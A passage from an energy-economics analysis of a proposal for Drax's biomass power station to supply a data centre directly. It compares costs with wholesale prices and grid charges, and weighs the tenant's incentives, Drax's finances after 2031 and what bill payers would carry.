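The fuel cost also depends on the exchange rate. If four-fifths of it is in dollars, as the government assumed for the support contract, a 10 per cent fall in the pound would add about £8 per megawatt-hour. Drax would probably want a price that rises with its fuel costs, while a tenant would probably want a fixed one.

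The totals include no charge for the carbon dioxide from the chimney, because the UK Emissions Trading Scheme does not charge for it. A charge at an illustrative £60 a tonne would add £56 to the cost of each megawatt-hour and almost £250m a year to the bill for a 500MW data centre. A combined-cycle gas plant would pay £24 per megawatt-hour at the same carbon price. Such a change looks unlikely soon, but a contract lasting 15 years or more would have to specify who pays if it happens.

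### Compared with wholesale prices

Wholesale prices have been volatile this year. In February 2026, TEAM Energy's *UK Wholesale Energy Prices* (2026) gave £75.40 per megawatt-hour for winter 2026 delivery. By late June, TEAM Energy quoted £98.00 for the same winter and £77.50 for summer 2027.

The war between the United States and Iran explains much of the rise. By October, prices for delivery in the following month had risen about 120 per cent since the war began, according to *UK power supply forecasts warn of 'tight winter days' as costs soar* (Shehadi, 2026). NESO says the conflict has restricted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz while European gas stores are below average, according to *Britain Expected to Be a Net Power Importer* (EconoTimes, 2026). Prices remain below their 2022 highs.

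Phase two will not start before 2028, so prices further ahead matter more. By late July Drax had sold power for 2027 at an average of £80.0 and for 2028 at £70.5, though it had sold only 0.2TWh for 2028. According to EMRS (2026), which handles CfD payments for the LCCC, the official reference price for winter 2025/26 was £84.75. A reasonable working figure for phase two is £80, about half the strike price in current money.

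Even the lowest cost in the table is above £80. This supports the government's view that Drax would lose money on most unsupported sales to the market. It also means the data centre cannot buy power at the wholesale price unless somebody else pays for part of the wood.

### What grid customers pay on top

Suppliers add charges to the wholesale price to pay for low-carbon subsidies, the capacity market, balancing the system and the transmission network. The levy that funds CfDs is the only published tariff in the table. EMRS's *Key Figures for Payments in 2025/26* (2026) puts it at £8.81 to £11.96 per megawatt-hour during the year. The other charges are rounded estimates for a large customer connected directly to the transmission network.

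| Charge | Rough cost, £/MWh | Would direct supply avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables Obligation, which funds older renewable plants | 25–33 | Yes, if the sale is exempt from supply licensing |
| CfD levy | 9–12 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Small-scale renewables and new nuclear | 10–12 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Capacity market | 5–10 | Yes, except on imports at winter peaks |
| Balancing the grid | 10–15 | Yes, except on imports |
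| Transmission network | 3–10 | Only partly, because a backup connection has standing charges |
| Total | About 60–90 | Most of it |

The charges in the table add £60 to £90 to a wholesale price of £80, so grid power costs £140 to £170. A tenant could therefore pay Drax £140 directly and probably spend no more than it would on the grid. Direct supply looks affordable mainly because it avoids these charges, which come to between £260m and £390m a year for a 500MW data centre at full load.

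These savings are uncertain over a long contract. The Renewables Obligation will shrink as older plants, including Drax, lose their support from 2027, while the CfD levy will probably grow as new wind farms open. In 2025 Ofgem began a review of how customers share the system's costs. If Ofgem moved more of these costs into standing charges based on connection size, a data centre with 500MW of backup would save much less. The partners would be unwise to agree a 15-year price that works only under today's charges.

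Government discounts are unlikely to help much. In November 2025 ministers said that from April 2027 they would cut electricity prices for data centres in some AI Growth Zones by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. Drax is outside these areas, and its bid to become a zone failed. A £14 discount would have saved the 100MW first phase about £12m a year.

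The Budget's Data Centre Covenant may add a cost. Nexithon Technologies says that, under the covenant, operators are expected to help lower electricity bills. Drax has not said what it or its partners would contribute.

#### Who pays the charges that Drax's customer avoids?

When a data centre takes a private supply, the cost of past subsidies does not fall, so suppliers recover it from everyone else. If the data centre would otherwise have connected to the grid, other customers lose its contribution of up to £260m to £390m a year. Spread evenly over Britain's electricity use, that is about £3 a year for a typical household, or half the saving of nearly £6 that ministers claimed for the new support contract.

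If the data centre would not otherwise exist, other customers lose nothing when it avoids charges, because it would never have paid them. This is a fair defence for a site that does not use the grid. But phase two would almost certainly rely on the grid for backup, and it should pay for that backup even if it rarely uses it.

### The tenant's calculation

At £151 per megawatt-hour, supplying 100MW all year costs about £132m, or roughly 5 per cent of the £2.5bn that Brookfield expects to go into the first phase. That phase will use grid supply rather than Drax's generators, but its bill should be similar once network charges and levies are included.

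The 5 per cent figure understates electricity's share of the costs because it compares one year's bill with a one-off investment. Over 15 years the bills would total about £2bn. If the tenant wrote off the whole £2.5bn over five years, its annual costs would be £500m for the investment and £132m for power, so electricity would make up about a fifth of the total. The true share is somewhat higher, since the buildings will last much longer than the chips.

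On these numbers, an extra £30 per megawatt-hour would raise the tenant's total costs by only about 4 per cent, and the tenant might gladly pay that to start sooner. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner report that some developers of viable projects have received grid connection dates in 2037 or later. They also cite a survey in which 48 per cent of developers named access to power as their biggest scheduling constraint.

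The more profitable the computing, the shorter the delay that would justify paying Drax's higher price. Suppose a tenant with 100MW of grid power would earn 25 per cent more than its costs, a profit of about £160m a year. Paying Drax £30 more per megawatt-hour would cost it £26m a year. Over 15 years, that would be worth paying to avoid a wait of more than about two and a half years for grid power. If income were only 10 per cent above costs, the wait would have to exceed six years. A right to switch to cheaper grid power later would lower both thresholds.

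All of this applies only if Drax delivers early. Phase two has a target date of 2028 to 2031, needs government consent and may have to queue for its backup connection. A tenant that can build a gas-powered site elsewhere within two years has little reason to pay for speed at Drax.

The data centre might still pay for protection from gas prices. At TEAM Energy's February price for winter 2026, about 79p a therm, the gas for an efficient plant would cost £54 per megawatt-hour of electricity, before the cost of carbon allowances and the plant itself. If gas prices tripled, the fuel alone would cost £162. That is plausible, since month-ahead gas prices have risen by about 180 per cent since the war began, according to Shehadi's article. Pellet prices depend more on the dollar, timber markets and shipping than on gas.

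A tenant could also have good reasons to refuse. It will replace its chips every five years or so, while Drax would want a contract long enough to justify its spending on boilers and fuel. Burning wood is also controversial. Action Network's petition already asks Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to drop the partnership, and a well-known technology company would be a much better target for campaigners.

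A company that already has a grid connection can buy renewable electricity without a direct supply from a power station. The data centre operator Global Switch has two long-term contracts that together cover more than 70 per cent of its UK electricity use, according to Drax Energy Solutions' *Global Switch secures long-term renewable electricity agreement*. Drax's retail business supported the latest deal. But a contract with a distant wind farm doesn't help a company still waiting for a grid connection, so Drax's best prospect is a tenant that urgently needs power, makes high profits per chip and has no strong objection to burning wood.

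### Drax's income after March 2031

A 500MW customer would provide useful extra income under the support contract, but it might have to cover most of the station's costs once support ends. The next table uses £98 per megawatt-hour, the middle of the estimates, as the running cost of supplying the data centre, then subtracts the £240m of fixed costs. It assumes the data centre uses its full supply or pays for it anyway.

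| Contract price, £/MWh | 500MW data centre | 1GW data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | £144m a year short | £47m a year short |
| 140 | £56m a year short | £128m a year surplus |
| 160 | £32m a year surplus | £303m a year surplus |

At £140, sales to a 500MW data centre would not quite cover the cost of keeping four units. Capacity market payments of around £60m would just fill the gap, if Drax could still earn them on its full dependable capacity. Selling to the grid on evenings when prices are high would also help. At 1GW, the station would be comfortably profitable without support if buyers were willing to pay £140. This may be why Drax talks about passing 1GW after 2031, since phase two alone would make little profit.

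A steady contract would still be worth a lot to the company. Biomass generation made adjusted EBITDA of £159m in the first half of 2026, down from £332m a year earlier, mainly because Drax had sold the power at lower prices. A fixed price for 15 years would end most of those swings. It should also help Drax to borrow. Two of its three credit rating agencies rate it just below investment grade, and it pays an average of 5.9 per cent on its debt.

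However, lenders would look closely at who had signed. A guarantee from a large technology company is much better security than a promise from Radiant, which still has to find customers for the computing.

#### Spending to extend the station's life

The station opened in two stages, in 1974 and 1986. Running it well beyond 2031 would mean replacing major parts of its boilers, turbines and controls. Drax has not published a budget for this. If the work cost £500m and Drax recovered it over 15 years at 8 per cent, it would need another £58m a year. That would add £13 per megawatt-hour if the data centre used 500MW, or £7 if it used a gigawatt. The extra £58m is more than the £32m surplus from a 500MW data centre paying £160 per megawatt-hour.

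Drax could probably afford to invest in its old boilers. Bioenergy Insight reports that Drax expects about £3bn of free cash flow from its existing operations between 2025 and 2031. But it plans to invest about £2bn in flexible and renewable energy over the same period, and it pays a growing dividend. Drax would have to weigh spending the remainder on old boilers against spending it on batteries and solar farms.

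#### Depending on one customer

If the tenant left after six years, Drax would still have its fixed costs and possibly contracts to buy 2.3Mt of pellets a year, worth about £400m at the prices assumed here. It could sell some of the pellets, probably at a loss if other buyers knew it had to sell. A large termination payment would protect Drax, but a tenant unsure how much computing it will need in six years would resist one.

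Drax Group is becoming less dependent on the power station. This summer it agreed to buy Bluefield Solar Income Fund, which it expects will help it become mainly a flexible generation, solar and wind business. The company could probably survive the closure of its biomass units, so the data centre matters more to the station's future than to the company's.

#### "Another 50 years"

Under Gardiner's prediction, which Stan quoted, the station would run until 2076, when its oldest parts will be more than a century old. A data centre contract is unlikely to last even half that long. Keeping wood-burning units running until 2076 would mean replacing so much equipment that it would amount to building a new power station within the existing one.

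The site's land and 4GW grid connection, however, could well be useful in 2076, and Drax is exploring new generation there that would not burn biomass. Gardiner's claim is believable if he meant the site, but nothing the partners have published supports it if he meant the generators that would supply phase two. A more reasonable hope is that those generators run for 10 to 20 years after 2031, if a customer pays for the refurbishment.

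JPMorgan's analysts were more careful. According to Nexithon Technologies, they wrote that the announcement could raise expectations of the station running beyond March 2031, not that the station would do so.

### Are bill payers supporting a plant for a private customer?

From 2027 to 2031, bill payers will give Drax about £470m a year, partly to keep four units staffed and maintained. A private customer such as the data centre could then buy power from those units for little more than the cost of the wood. Critics can fairly object that bill payers would be covering the station's other costs.

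Dividing Drax's estimated £240m of fixed costs by output gives the data centre a share of about £100m a year. If the data centre's price covered only running costs, supported sales would have to cover that £100m instead. The data centre would also avoid the levy that funds Drax's own top-ups. Those top-ups cost roughly £1.50 for each megawatt-hour used in Britain, so a 500MW data centre on the grid would pay about £7m a year towards them.

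Drax can reply that it bears the fixed costs whether or not anyone builds a data centre, because it has to keep all four units available. Selling extra power therefore does not make bill payers worse off, as long as the data centre covers the extra costs, the extra power earns no top-ups, and the supported output stays the same. Bill payers might gain. If Drax was making £150m a year from the station and the data centre added £100m, the profit-sharing terms would return £39m to the LCCC, assuming that income from direct supply counts.

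That reply is sound but incomplete, because Drax would keep the other £61m. Ministers justified the strike price as what the station needed to stay open on its supported output alone. By that reasoning, a station with a second paying customer needs less support. Drax could answer that it agreed a price for a service and may use its spare capacity as it likes, as most commercial contracts allow. The consent requirement gives the government a chance to reopen the question, and it could reasonably ask for a larger share of the gain.

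The government would also have to watch the price of the electricity, because Drax would be selling it to a data centre in which it was a partner. Argus Media describes the profit share as based on the station's revenue less allowable costs and investment. If Drax sold the power cheaply and took its profit from the data centre instead, the station's profit would look smaller and the LCCC would receive less. The government could guard against this by insisting on the price an unrelated buyer would pay.

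This will all be hard to explain to households. Ofgem's energy price cap will rise by 26 per cent in January 2027, according to Enerdata's *Ofgem plans to increase UK energy price cap by 26% starting 2027* (2026), mostly because of wholesale gas prices unrelated to Drax.

The top-ups stop after March 2031. From then on, supporters' claim that a private customer is paying for a station the public used to fund will be true only if the price covers the station's fixed costs. A price of £120 would not cover them, even with a gigawatt of demand. Drax would then have a reason to ask for a new subsidy, and ministers would find it harder to refuse because billions of pounds of computers would depend on the station.
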